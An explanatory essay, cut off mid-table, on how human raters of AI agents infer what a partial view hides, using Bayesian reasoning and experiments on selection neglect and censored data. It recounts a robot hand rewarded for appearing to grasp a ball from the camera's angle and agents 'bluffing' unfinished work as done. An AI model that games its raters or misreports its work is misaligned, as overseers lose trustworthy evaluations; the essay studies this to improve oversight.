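# How human raters infer what happened off screen when judging agents

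## What a rater sees and what can be concluded from it

People who rate the work of AI agents usually see only part of it and infer the rest. In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better, and the hand's controller learned from the answers. The hand held nothing in some of the clips that people approved. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) explains that the robot had placed its hand in the camera's line of sight to the ball, which made it look as if it had a grip. The team then added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats the episode as a case of false belief, in which the evaluators rewarded the robot because they mistakenly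 thought it had grasped the ball.

Here, an agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or moving a robot's joints. Its trajectory is the full sequence of those actions and their effects in one run. A rater is a person who scores or compares the agent's behaviour, and the view is the part of the trajectory, or the report of it, that the rater gets. An off-screen event is anything in the trajectory that the view does not show, even if it happened inside the frame. For example, the gap between the hand and the ball was in front of the camera, but a flat picture does not show depth. The rater belief is the set of probabilities that the rater gives to the possible trajectories behind the view. Few raters would put numbers on these probabilities, but any score they give depends on something like them.

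Lang and Forré distinguish a partial view from two other reasons a rating can go wrong. A rater may see the whole trajectory but lack the competence to judge it, as with a long mathematical proof, or may understand it fully but be unable to put a number on how much they value it. Showing the rater more of the run would not fix either problem. The discussion here concerns raters who could judge the run if they saw all of it.

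### What ratings decide

Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how they fare with real users, opened a leaderboard for agents in 2026, and in August of that year it presented the rankings as a guide to which model to use for a given kind of task. The leaderboard's first version combined five signals. Three rest on the user's judgement: whether the user clicked approve or disapprove, whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages, and whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction. The other two come from the machine record: how fast the agent recovers from a failed command, and whether it tries to use a tool that does not exist. In one week the platform handled 160,480 tasks, and an average session contained about 16.5 tool calls, which are requests by the agent to do things such as run a command, write a file or search the web. A user who opens the finished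 spreadsheet and clicks approve without looking at anything else has rated the run without seeing any of these calls.

Raters can see much more than that. In *Computer Agent Arena*, a platform for agents that operate a desktop computer, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two anonymous agents carry out the same task on identical machines. They recorded both screens and played the recordings side by side to the user who had set the task. They used 2,201 votes from 1,058 users to rank 12 agents. These raters saw nearly everything that appeared on the screen, but they would have missed what a script did to a file that nobody opened.

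The other use of ratings is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human judgements supply the reward that the agent learns to pursue. Developers have applied this method, or close variants, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues behind the robot hand, describes the procedure. As the agent acts, software cuts its trajectories into segments and sends pairs of them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declares them impossible to compare. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward. These steps run continuously, so the agent's next attempts reflect what people liked about the last ones.

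The raters in that experiment, who were contractors, had very little information. They read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The software picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, so the clips were not a random sample. This feedback was often enough, and on some tasks the agents did better than agents trained on the true score. On the Atari game Qbert, however, the agent trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

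### Bayes' rule and a report that leaves out the tests

How much should a rater conclude from a partial view? The standard answer comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Write H for a hypothesis about what happened in the run and V for the view. Then

P(H | V) = P(V | H) × P(H) / P(V).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the rater sees anything. P(V | H) is the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly this view if the hypothesis is true. Their product, divided by the overall probability of the view, gives the posterior, the probability the rater should assign to the hypothesis after seeing the view. The rule also applies when a report leaves something out, because that report is still a view with a likelihood under each hypothesis.

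Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug but doesn't mention tests. The numbers in this example are invented. The rater knows from experience with this agent that in 70% of bug-fixing jobs it runs the tests and they pass, in 10% it runs them and they fail, and in 20% it doesn't run them. The rater also knows that the agent mentions passing tests 90% of the time and failing tests 30% of the time, and never mentions tests it didn't run.

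| What happened | Prior | Probability of silence | Prior × probability | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run and passed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Tests run and failed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Tests not run | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The products add up to 0.34, the share of all reports that don't mention tests. Dividing each product by 0.34 gives the last column. When a report doesn't mention tests, the probability that they ran and passed falls from 0.7 to about 0.21, and the most likely explanation is that the agent never ran them. A rater who doesn't notice the omission, or who notices it but draws no conclusion from it, stays at 0.7.

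The last of those reporting habits is the most generous assumption in the example, because some agents claim to have done work they haven't. Arena calls presenting incomplete work as complete "bluffing". When an agent does this, raters need to discount the claims in its report as well as the omissions.

### Four ways for evidence to go missing

The result depends on the middle column, the probability of silence, which reflects why something goes unmentioned in the report. If the cause of the silence were different, the right conclusion would be too, even if the report were word for word the same. Four causes matter for raters: chance, a selection rule, a limit on what the record can hold, and a choice by someone with an interest in the outcome. The theory of these causes comes from statistics and the psychology of reasoning, so using it here extends it to AI agents, which it wasn't developed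 for.

Data lost by chance is the easy case. The statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into classes in 1976, and *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates them with a school survey of age, gender and obesity. If some pupils accidentally lose their questionnaires, the remaining forms are a smaller sample of the same school, and the analyst can ignore the gaps. Rubin's term for this is "missing completely at random". It also applies to log lines lost to a network fault that drops one line in twenty, regardless of content. If such a fault dropped the line about tests, the rater should stay at 0.7.

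The case is slightly harder when teenagers of 15 to 18 refuse to give their weight and younger pupils comply. The gaps now depend on age, but the school knows everyone's age, so the analyst can estimate the obesity rate within each age group from those who answered, then average those rates according to each group's true share of the school. Such data are called "missing at random", which several statisticians have called a misnomer because the randomness holds only among pupils of the same age. For a rater, the counterpart would be logs that go missing more often in long runs than in short ones, and comparing runs of similar length removes the distortion. The problem is worse when obese pupils hide their weight because they are obese. Whether a value is missing then depends on the value itself, and adjusting for age and gender no longer corrects the estimate.

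How runs were selected determines which features of the sample a rater can learn from. Suppose a rater sees ten runs by a coding agent, all of them successful and all of them Python jobs. If someone picked the runs because they were Python jobs, the ten successes are evidence that the agent is good at Python, but the absence of other programming languages is uninformative. If someone picked them because they succeeded, the perfect record is uninformative. The absence of other languages then suggests that the agent may do poorly in them, provided it had such jobs to do, because successes in those languages would also have been eligible.

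Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, built this logic into Bayes' rule by adding a term S, which equals 1 for data that can reach the observer and 0 for data that the filter removes. They then tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 100 students saw twenty small birds from an unexplored island, all with "plaxium blood", and judged which other animals would have it too. Some students learned that the expedition had sampled only small birds, others that it had kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The second group should generalise less, because the expedition would have kept a large bird that tested positive, but their sample had none. Across four experiments, people did generalise less under the second rule, even though both groups saw the same birds. That counts against the claim that people always ignore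 selection, although these students had the rule explained to them, and raters of agents often have to guess it. Treating a selected sample as if it were a random draw is called selection neglect.

A cap makes all values beyond it look the same in the record. If a platform stops the clock at 60 minutes, it records 60 both for a run that needed 61 minutes and for one that would have needed five hours. Statisticians call such data censored. If three runs are recorded at 20, 40 and 60 minutes, we know only that their true average is at least 40. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) describes the more general concept of coarse data, in which an observation can be any set of possible values, not just an exact value or a blank. The capped "60" is the set "60 or more". A log viewer that shows only the first 200 lines has a similar effect. Tests normally come at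 the end of a job, so their absence from a truncated log is weak evidence that the agent didn't run them. But the rater does learn that the log reached the limit, which is a sign of trouble if this agent's long runs tend to go badly.

The last cause is nondisclosure, where someone who knows the facts decides which to pass on and stays silent about the rest. The clearest example is a puzzle that Grünwald and Halpern analyse in *Updating Probabilities* alongside the better-known Monty Hall problem. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a does not know which. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. At least one of them must, so a expects to learn nothing about his own fate. The jailer says "b". Prisoner a now reasons that either he or c will live, so he raises his estimate of his chance of living from 1/3 to 1/2.

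Whether that is right depends on how the jailer chooses a name when b and c are both to die. If he tosses a coin, he is half as likely to say "b" when a is the survivor as when c is, so a's chance stays at 1/3. If he avoids naming c whenever he can, he says "b" in both cases, and the answer of 1/2 happens to be correct. If this second jailer said "c", it would mean that b lives and a dies, because he would have said "b" if he could. Hearing a true statement is therefore different from merely learning that it is true, because the listener also has to consider what else the speaker could have said, and when.

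The listener may skip this step when the message is equally probable under every possibility it leaves open. Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin formulated this condition, called coarsening at random, in 1991. Random loss of a log line satisfies it. So does a fixed time cap, since every run of an hour or more is certain to produce the record "60"; the rater only has to read that record as 60 minutes or more, not as exactly 60. The silent bug report fails badly, because its probabilities under the three possibilities it leaves open are 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather rarely.

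Taking a message at face value is correct only if every outcome consistent with the message was equally likely to produce it, and sometimes no rule for choosing messages can meet that condition. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which a speaker sees the roll of a fair die and tells a listener either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". A roll of 1 always produces the first message and a roll of 6 always produces the second, so a roll of 3 would have to produce each message with certainty, which is impossible. If the speaker tosses a coin to choose the message on a 3 or a 4, then after "1 to 4" the probability that the roll was a 1 or a 2 is 2/3, whereas the face-value reading gives 1/2.

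In practice the four causes mix, and an agent can end up in the jailer's position without intending to deceive. In the robot hand example, the camera could not show depth, a limit that at first favoured nobody. Training then reinforced whichever movements people approved of, including some that looked right only from the camera's angle. The resulting behaviour fitted the camera's blind spot about as well as if someone with a stake in the ratings had arranged it.

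### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Failing to find evidence of something can be evidence that it doesn't exist or didn't happen, despite the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works out when this is so. If the evidence is more probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, finding it makes the hypothesis more probable, so looking for it without finding it must make the hypothesis less probable. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has come by, and Sherlock Holmes could infer from a dog's failure to bark that the dog knew the intruder.

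Stephens attaches two provisos, and both apply to raters. The first is that background knowledge can make an absence of evidence uninformative. If a friend staying at the cabin covers up every bear track, clean snow is equally probable with and without a bear, so the owner learns nothing from it. Similarly, if an agent routinely deletes its temporary logs, a rater learns nothing from their absence. The second proviso is that somebody must actually have looked, because a person who never goes outside will see no tracks whatever the bears do. A rater who searches the log and finds no errors and a rater who never opens it can both truthfully write "saw no errors", but only the first has learned anything about the run.

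The inference thus needs a premise about the observer or the source as well as one about the world. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, connects this with what logicians call the closed-world assumption, that a proof would have turned up if there were one. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* takes up the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's related idea of epistemic coverage. A source covers a subject well if the people who rely on it come to hear of a high proportion of the facts in that subject. A status report that always has a line for tests covers testing, but one that the agent composes freely may not, and a rater who has read only one such report can hardly tell whether it does.

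Stephens's argument gives the direction of the change in belief but not its size. In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) start from the principle that an absence should count for more the less one expected it. In the bug report example, the effect of silence depends heavily on how often the agent mentions tests that passed, even with every other number unchanged. If it mentions them 99% of the time, silence lowers the belief that the tests ran and passed from 0.7 to 0.03. At 50%, the belief falls to 0.56. At 10%, it stays at 0.7, because the agent is then just as likely to mention tests when they passed as when they did not. If the agent never mentions passing tests and only sometimes mentions failing ones, silence raises the belief slightly, to 0.72.

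In two experiments, Hsu and colleagues varied how strongly people should expect an absence and asked them how they interpreted it. People dismissed some absences as coincidence and took others as signs of a real pattern, in a way that fitted a simple Bayesian model. The subjects were looking for patterns in data, not rating agents. Together with the plaxium studies, the result makes it reasonable to hold raters to the Bayesian standard, since people can come close to it when the task draws attention to the missing evidence. These studies don't establish how close a hurried contractor would come when reading a tidy summary with no particular reason to think about tests.

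### Errors and wrong guesses

With a benchmark, "error" can mean a departure of the rater's belief from the belief that the evidence supports. A wrong guess is not necessarily an error in this sense. Suppose a thousand bug fixes follow the invented numbers exactly. Of these, 340 come with a silent report, and in 70 of those 340 the tests ran and passed. A rater who gives each silent report a 0.21 probability that the tests ran and passed will look too pessimistic in those 70 cases but has made no error. A rater who stays at 0.7 will look well calibrated in the same 70 cases but expects 238 runs with passing tests among the 340. A single run cannot show which rater is reasoning badly.

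Two raters can also disagree even if both reason well, because they have had different experience of the agent. A rater can arrive at 0.7 in two ways. One rater wrongly believes that this agent hardly ever mentions passing tests, and reasons correctly from that belief. Another knows that the agent nearly always mentions them but fails to apply that knowledge. Both mistakes damage the rating equally, but the first rater needs facts about the agent, while the second needs something that draws attention to the omission.

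The benchmark is accurate on average but can be wrong about any particular run. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this point in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using a formal model of ratings from partial views. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and how its environment works, and who applied Bayes' rule without error, would give ratings that match the agent's true performance on average, even without seeing any of the runs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and real raters fall short of each condition: they know the agent's habits roughly or not at all, and they have to guess why something is missing from the view.

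## Predicting belief when the visible evidence is a selected or capped sample

Experiments suggest that when a selection rule or a cap limits what people can see, they average the visible evidence and correct too little, or not at all, for what is missing. Anyone who knows what is missing can therefore predict the direction of a rater's error and sometimes its approximate size. The experiments come from economics and psychology, and none involved AI agents. Participants judged hidden numbers, urns, start-ups, crime figures, newspaper sales and the speed of other people's work.

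### Six numbers, two of them hidden

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) provides the most precise measurement of selection neglect. In each task, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed. The participant had to estimate their average. They first saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added randomly chosen numbers from the other side to make three. The rest stayed hidden. Enke designed this to resemble news sources and social networks that pass on what fits their audience's beliefs. Participants knew the rule, had to answer questions about it correctly before starting, and earned more for accurate estimates.

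In the fifth task, participants saw 150 first, and nearly all would have guessed "above 100". The computer then showed 110, 130 and 70. It would have shown any other number above 100, so the two hidden numbers must each be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The correct estimate is (150 + 110 + 130 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 100. The four visible numbers average 115, and the median answer was 110.

A control group did the same task, but for each number hidden from the main group, it saw a 70 if the number was below 100 and a 130 if it was above. The two groups had the same information, but the control group's median answer was 100. Its answers were close to correct in all eight tasks, so difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the main group's errors.

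Enke expresses the error as a neglect parameter, χ (the Greek letter chi):

χ = (b − b_B) / (b_N − b_B)

Here b is the participant's estimate, b_B is the correct Bayesian estimate and b_N is the plain average of the visible numbers. A participant who corrects fully scores 0, and one who ignores the hidden numbers scores 1. The median answer in the fifth task gives (110 − 100) / (115 − 100), or about 0.67. The denominator, 15, is the error that full neglect would cause. It equals the hidden share of the evidence times the gap between the visible average and the expected hidden average, or 2/6 × (115 − 70). Neglect therefore causes a larger error when more of the evidence is hidden and when the hidden part differs more from the visible part.

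Across all eight tasks, the 74 people in the main group showed between 0.4 and 0.6 more neglect than the 38 in the control group, depending on the statistical method. This mistake made their estimates worth less, an average of €6.33 compared with €10.32 in the control group.

Few people corrected halfway, even though the average χ was about one half. For each person, Enke found the value of χ that fitted the most answers, and for 60% of participants it was 0 or 1. Many people were inconsistent from task to task, but 53% gave at least three answers that matched a single value, and 87% of these were either exact Bayesians or complete neglecters. The inconsistent participants leaned towards neglect, with an average χ of about 0.35.

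### Why the hidden numbers drop out

People might neglect hidden evidence because they never think of it, or because they think of it but can't work out how to correct for it. Enke ran further versions of the experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

In one version, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random, so there was no selection to correct for and the best guess for each hidden number was 100. Participants split in much the same way as before, with many averaging only the four numbers on the screen. Their errors therefore went beyond misunderstanding selection, since they also ignored what they knew about numbers hidden at random.

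Another comparison made the arithmetic harder without making the hidden numbers harder to infer. In both versions, a participant who had guessed "above 100" could be sure every hidden number was 70. In the simple version all the high numbers were 130, so a screen might show 130 four times. In the complex version it might show 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version, even though people spent longer on it. Neglect fell by a similar amount when Enke kept the varied numbers but cut the draws from six to two. In both easier versions the median participant showed no neglect. People who are busy processing the visible numbers seem to have less attention left for the hidden ones.

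When Enke added a hint to the instructions and the screen telling participants to also pay attention to the numbers they were not shown, median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Most people already had the knowledge they needed, since almost 80% gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above 100, or only from below. Some participants still neglected the missing numbers after the hint, so they probably did struggle with the correction itself.

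Feedback did not help. One group first solved six practice tasks and, after each round, saw their own estimate, the true average and what they would have earned. They then did the same eight tasks as everyone else and showed just as much neglect. One likely reason is that the true average varies unpredictably from task to task. In the fifth task, the hidden numbers were 70 and 90, so the true average was 103.3. Someone who answered 110 would learn that they were 6.7 too high, which looks like bad luck. In an earlier series of experiments, Enke also showed participants two other people's estimates, but the participants largely kept their own.

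Explicit teaching may work better than feedback, but the results aren't available yet. *Selective Information Processing*, a registered field experiment due to run until the end of December 2026, is testing a short video that explains how people neglect information they don't observe.

### Known rules and vague ones

Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show, but a rater looking at an agent's log often doesn't know how its contents were chosen. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) varied what participants knew about the selection in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It showed every red ball but only one in ten of the blue ones.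 The participant then guessed the number of red balls in the urn and stated how confident they were.

This filter is so severe that even an urn with only 10 red balls produces a visible sample that is about half red. Anyone who treats the sample as representative will guess 60 far too often.

Participants were in three groups of 62. The first group knew the exact rule and guessed 60 in 31.3% of cases, close to the true frequency of one third. The second group knew that some of the five draws would be missing but not which ones, and guessed 60 in 53.1% of cases. The third group knew only that they would see a varying number of balls, and guessed 60 in 56.6% of cases. Telling people that the sample was incomplete therefore had very little effect unless they also knew the rule, and statistical training made no difference.

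All three groups were equally confident, and their confidence grew as the rounds went on. This is strange for the two groups without the rule, because they knew that no urn contained more than 60% red balls, yet they kept seeing samples that were almost entirely red. López-Pérez and colleagues do not call these participants irrational, because treating a sample as random is one possible assumption about an unknown rule. But the participants kept seeing more evidence against that assumption.

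Among people who did know the rule, Enke found a great deal of neglect, while López-Pérez and colleagues found none. The answer format may partly explain this apparent disagreement. When participants have only three possible guesses, as in the study by López-Pérez and colleagues, a small error often leaves the guess unchanged, and individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the group's total. Enke's participants could give any number from 50 to 150, so smaller errors showed up.

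Correcting for the missing draws is also much easier in the urn task. Every red ball appears and every round has five draws, so participants only have to divide the number of red balls by five instead of by the number of balls on the screen. In Enke's task, participants had to count the missing numbers, work out what they could be and include them in the average. The difference fits Enke's finding that neglect shrinks when the numbers are simple. It also fits the plaxium experiments by Hayes and colleagues, in which students responded sensibly to a rule stated in plain words and had no sums to do.

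Professional experience with filtered data may not be enough to stop people from neglecting the filter. The evidence is *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 draft marked preliminary and incomplete, so the figures may change. The study tested 182 captains of the Colombian National Police, a rank whose work includes predicting crime from citizens' reports. The captains saw pairs of fictitious neighbourhoods, with the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate (the chance that a crime gets reported) for each, and said which had more crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 30 reports at a rate of 19% had about 158 crimes, while one with 60 reports at 40% had 150.

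When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, the captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When the reporting rates reversed the order, as in this example, they were right only 41% of the time, which is below chance. They had a calculator on the screen and a minute for each decision. In one round they could choose one extra fact to see alongside the reports, and 36% chose something other than the reporting rate. The captains still neglected the reporting rates when they later made predictions without distracting details about the neighbourhoods. Some also received advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates, but those who tended to neglect the rates often overrode the advice when it contradicted the raw counts.

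So an exact rule helps some people a lot, mainly when it is easy to apply. The police results suggest that people must also believe the rule matters, and they may not believe this just because they see a number on a screen.

### Learning from projects that somebody chose

A common kind of selection happens when people see results only for things that someone thought worth doing. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied this with an investment game played by 192 participants in a Berlin laboratory. Each project was a roll of three ten-sided dice and succeeded if they totalled at least 22. An investor saw only one die before deciding whether to invest. In the high-stakes rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so it was worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 29%. Investors knew these rules and could consult a growing record of past projects.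 In the main version, the record contained only projects that two other players had invested in, each after seeing a different die.

An investor who sees a 6 should decline, because only 15% of such projects succeed. The correct policy is to invest only on a 9 or a 10. Suppose the other players invest whenever their own die shows 6 or more. Every project in their record then has one good die that the investor can't see. Among the recorded projects where the investor's own die was a 6, 30% succeeded, just enough to make investing look worthwhile. An investor who takes the record at face value will therefore invest on a 6 or higher.

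As this reasoning predicts, participants invested too often, even though they had been given the full rules. The bias disappeared when all the players in a group saw the same die, because the others' choices then reflected only what the investor could also see. It grew worse when a computer that backed only winners replaced one of the players. The more skilfully a record is selected, the more it misleads someone who ignores the selection. In a second, online experiment, Barron and colleagues classified individual participants and found that an overwhelming majority were at least partly naive, though less so when the process was simpler.

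People can also acknowledge that a sample is biased and still follow it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people to bet on which of two unnamed founders, a college graduate or a dropout, was more likely to have built a billion-dollar company. Beforehand, some participants saw five successful founders who had graduated, while others saw five who had dropped out. Both sets of founders came from the same companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), each of which had at least one graduate and one dropout among its founders. The examples therefore gave no reason to prefer graduates or dropouts.

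The examples came with a note that there were plenty of cases on the other side. The analysis covered only the 1,317 people who answered the comprehension questions correctly. For those who saw examples, one of these questions was about why the researchers had picked those examples. Among people who saw examples of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples.

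Even a very slight change in belief can flip a bet, but the confidence ratings suggest that the gap of 55 percentage points does not exaggerate the shift in belief. At least three quarters of those who saw examples were "fairly confident" or more in their choice, and many gave reasons why graduates or dropouts do better, although the researchers had offered none. Lifchits and colleagues did not test whether a stronger warning would work, but their result shows that correctly answering "How were these examples chosen?" is poor evidence that someone has adjusted for the selection.

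### Capped records and censorship bias

People can usually see which values in a record have hit a cap, and this helps them correct for it. Feiler (2012), in *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments*, found that they don't correct far enough, and called this the censorship bias. *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, a later article Feiler wrote with Jordan Tong and Richard Larrick, reports four studies of the bias in demand estimates and risk taking.

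In the first study of the dissertation, 108 students watched a newspaper company's sales over 30 periods and estimated the average demand. Sales can't exceed stock, so whenever the paper sold out, the students learned only that demand had been at least as high as the stock. They knew demand followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The true average was 575.

| Share of periods in which stock ran out | Average estimate of demand |
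|---|---|
| About 25% | 568 |
| About 50% | 548 |
| About 75% | 530 |

Because stock ran out three times in four, sales averaged about 493. The students' final estimates were about 33 above the average sales they had seen, making up roughly two fifths of the shortfall from the true average. A standard statistical formula applied to the same sales figures did much better and came close to the true average.

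Stopping early can also cap what people see. Feiler had 39 students play a fishing game in which every red fish earned money and a single blue fish wiped out that trip's earnings. They could end a trip whenever they liked, but then they normally didn't learn when the blue fish would have come. Students who never learned this estimated that the pond held 19.2 fish on average, while students who were shown it estimated 25.1. The actual number was 24. The first group had come to see the pond as more dangerous than it was, and they also quit sooner, after 9.4 casts instead of 12.2 on the trips they ended by choice.

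Making people think about the missing amounts reduced the bias, as it did in Enke's experiment. In another newspaper study, with 147 business students, those who saw only sales underestimated average demand by 38. Others had to guess the actual demand in each period, which made them consider the sales they had missed, and they underestimated average demand by 12.5.

### The direction depends on which end is missing

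In the newspaper studies the cap removed high values, so estimates came out too low. Feiler also tested the reverse, hiding low values instead. Twenty people solved word-search puzzles, and Feiler used their times to build a record of 40 performances for each solver. Another 48 people then judged each solver's average time. For half of the judges, Feiler set a deadline at each solver's own average. These judges saw the exact time if the solver was late, and otherwise saw only that the solver had met the deadline.

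This arrangement hides the fast times. The judges overestimated the true average of 84 seconds by 9.0 seconds, even though the instructions had told them not to simply average the times they could see. Judges who saw every time were almost exactly right. The error was larger for the more variable workers (11.2 seconds) than for the steadier ones (6.7 seconds), because the variable workers' slow days were fully visible but their fast days were not. As a result, the variable workers fell in the rankings.

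A cap on the amount of work instead hides the best performances. In a further study, 22 people judged three workers who could complete an average of 62, 66 and 70 tasks a day but never received more than 66. The judges underestimated these averages by 1.3, 2.3 and 3.3 tasks respectively. Because they underestimated the best worker most, they put the gap between best and worst at about 6 tasks, when it was really 8.

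### Noticing that something is missing

In Feiler's studies, a label marked each capped value. Often there is no label, and people must infer from the shape of the data that something has been removed. In *Censor Detection*, Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp (2021) showed people a chart of online ratings for a restaurant and asked them to draw the chart they would expect from a larger set of ratings. People were more likely to fill in missing values where the sample had few observations, such as very few one-star ratings, or where its shape didn't match the one they expected.

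The researchers compared these drawings with several models, including one that copied the sample, a Bayesian model that assumed no censoring, and a Bayesian model that allowed for it. A simple average of the sample and people's prior expectations fit best, though it failed where the data were sparse. In a later abstract, also called *Censor Detection*, Connor Desai, Kemp and Hayes (2023) describe the same pattern and add that the averaging model beat the Bayesian one only for some distributions. Neither abstract gives effect sizes.

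If this is right, people need expectations that the sample can violate in order to notice that evidence is missing. Almost everyone knows roughly what restaurant ratings look like. A person with no such expectations has no basis for estimating what was left out, and will probably assume it resembles the sample.

### Extrapolating to ratings of agents

Everything from here on applies these findings to AI agents, where nobody in these studies tested them. The numbers in the examples are invented.

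A highlight reel is a selected sample in which every visible run went well. Suppose a developer runs an agent 20 times and publishes five recordings, all of successes. A rater who knows similar agents has reason to think that about 40% of the other 15 runs succeeded. The correct estimate of the success rate is then (5 + 6) / 20, or 55%, while the face-value estimate is 100%. If neglect averages one half, as it did in Enke's main experiment, a panel of raters will give an average estimate of about 78%. If the panel also splits as Enke's participants did, many individual estimates will be near 55% or near 100%. The raters would then disagree about whether the unseen runs count, and the panel's average would not show it.

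The value of one half is only a rough guide, because it comes from a task with an exact rule and full information about the possible values, and raters of agents rarely have either. Raters may also be more suspicious of a company's promotional material than of a computer in a laboratory. But in the closest evidence on that point, a 2009 study cited by Barron and colleagues, both expert and novice investors failed to allow for mutual fund companies advertising only their best funds. A disclaimer that the clips are "selected examples" would probably do little, given how people bet after acknowledging the bias in the success stories. Including some failures should help more, since the reason for the selection mattered less in the first plaxium experiment once students also saw a few animals without the property.

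Sampled logs can make an agent look worse than it is. If a log viewer keeps every error line but only one in ten routine lines, a run with 5 errors and 450 routine lines will appear as 5 errors and 45 routine lines, so an error rate of about 1% will look like 10%. This is the urn experiment with errors in place of red balls. Printing the exact rule beside the log should help many raters because the correction is simple, but a notice that "some lines are not shown" probably won't. If the viewer picks lines purely at random, the error rate will be right on average, but raters may still trust a handful of lines too much and forget what they already know about the agent, as Enke's participants did with the random sample.

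Comparing agents is harder when their logs differ in completeness. If one agent records all its failed commands and another records only a third, a log showing 12 failures for the first means 12 actual failures, while a log showing 6 for the second means 18. A rater who counts only the visible failures will prefer the worse agent. The Colombian captains got decisions of this kind wrong 59% of the time even when they were shown the reporting rates, which raters usually don't have.

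For capped records, the direction of the error follows from which end is missing:

| What the rater sees | What the cap hides | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped at a time limit, recorded as taking exactly that long | The longest times | The agent seems faster than it is |
| Runs marked only as "finished on time", with exact times for late ones | The shortest times | The agent seems slower than it is |
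| A test on which strong agents get full marks | The highest ability | Strong agents seem weaker, and more alike |
| A score of zero for every failed run, however much damage it did | The worst outcomes | Failures seem less serious |

Feiler's studies tested cases much like those in the second and third rows. The first row mirrors the second, and the last applies the same logic to harm.

A time limit can make an agent look both quicker and less capable than it is. Suppose five runs would need 20, 40, 50, 90 and 150 minutes, an average of 70. With a limit of 60 minutes, the recorded times are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 60, which average 46. A rater who corrects for two fifths of the shortfall, as the students did with the newspaper sales, will guess about 56. If the dashboard drops the two unfinished runs, the average falls to 37, and the rater may not realise that a correction is needed. A rater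 who counts those two runs as failures will conclude that the agent can do only three of the five jobs, although it would have finished all five with more time.

A user who stops the agent whenever a run seems to drag on is in a similar position to the students in the fishing game. The user sees every early breakdown but never finds out how much longer the stopped runs would have gone well, so they may trust the agent with less than it can handle.

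Whether the limit is fixed or varies may also matter. In the first newspaper study, people corrected further when stock was the same in every period than when it varied slightly, by about 17 papers on average. With a fixed limit, the capped values are all the same number, which is easier to notice. A column of runs that all took exactly 60 minutes should therefore make a rater more suspicious than a column of runs that each hit a different limit, even if the limits cut off just as much.

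## Predicting belief when the agent leaves something out

When someone who knows a fact keeps quiet about it, people become more pessimistic, but usually not pessimistic enough, and they often don't notice the silence. Unlike a filtered log or a capped clock, an agent's own report contains what the agent chose to include, so the right conclusion from a gap depends on what the agent would have written if the news had been better. Economists have a precise theory of such silences. Researchers have compared it with the behaviour of students guessing numbers and of cinema audiences, and psychologists have studied how shoppers treat missing details, but none of these studies involved people rating AI agents.

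### Why silence can mean the worst

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the central argument in 1981. Suppose a product has a quality from 1 to 5, with each level equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it or say nothing, but can't lie. The seller wants buyers to think the quality is as high as possible. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, 3, so a seller with a 5 would gain by proving it. Silence would then come only from levels 1 to 4, and buyers would lower their expectation to 2.5. A seller with a 4 would then gain by proving it too, and the same reasoning applies to 3 and then 2.

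| Levels still silent | What buyers should expect | Best silent level, which gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
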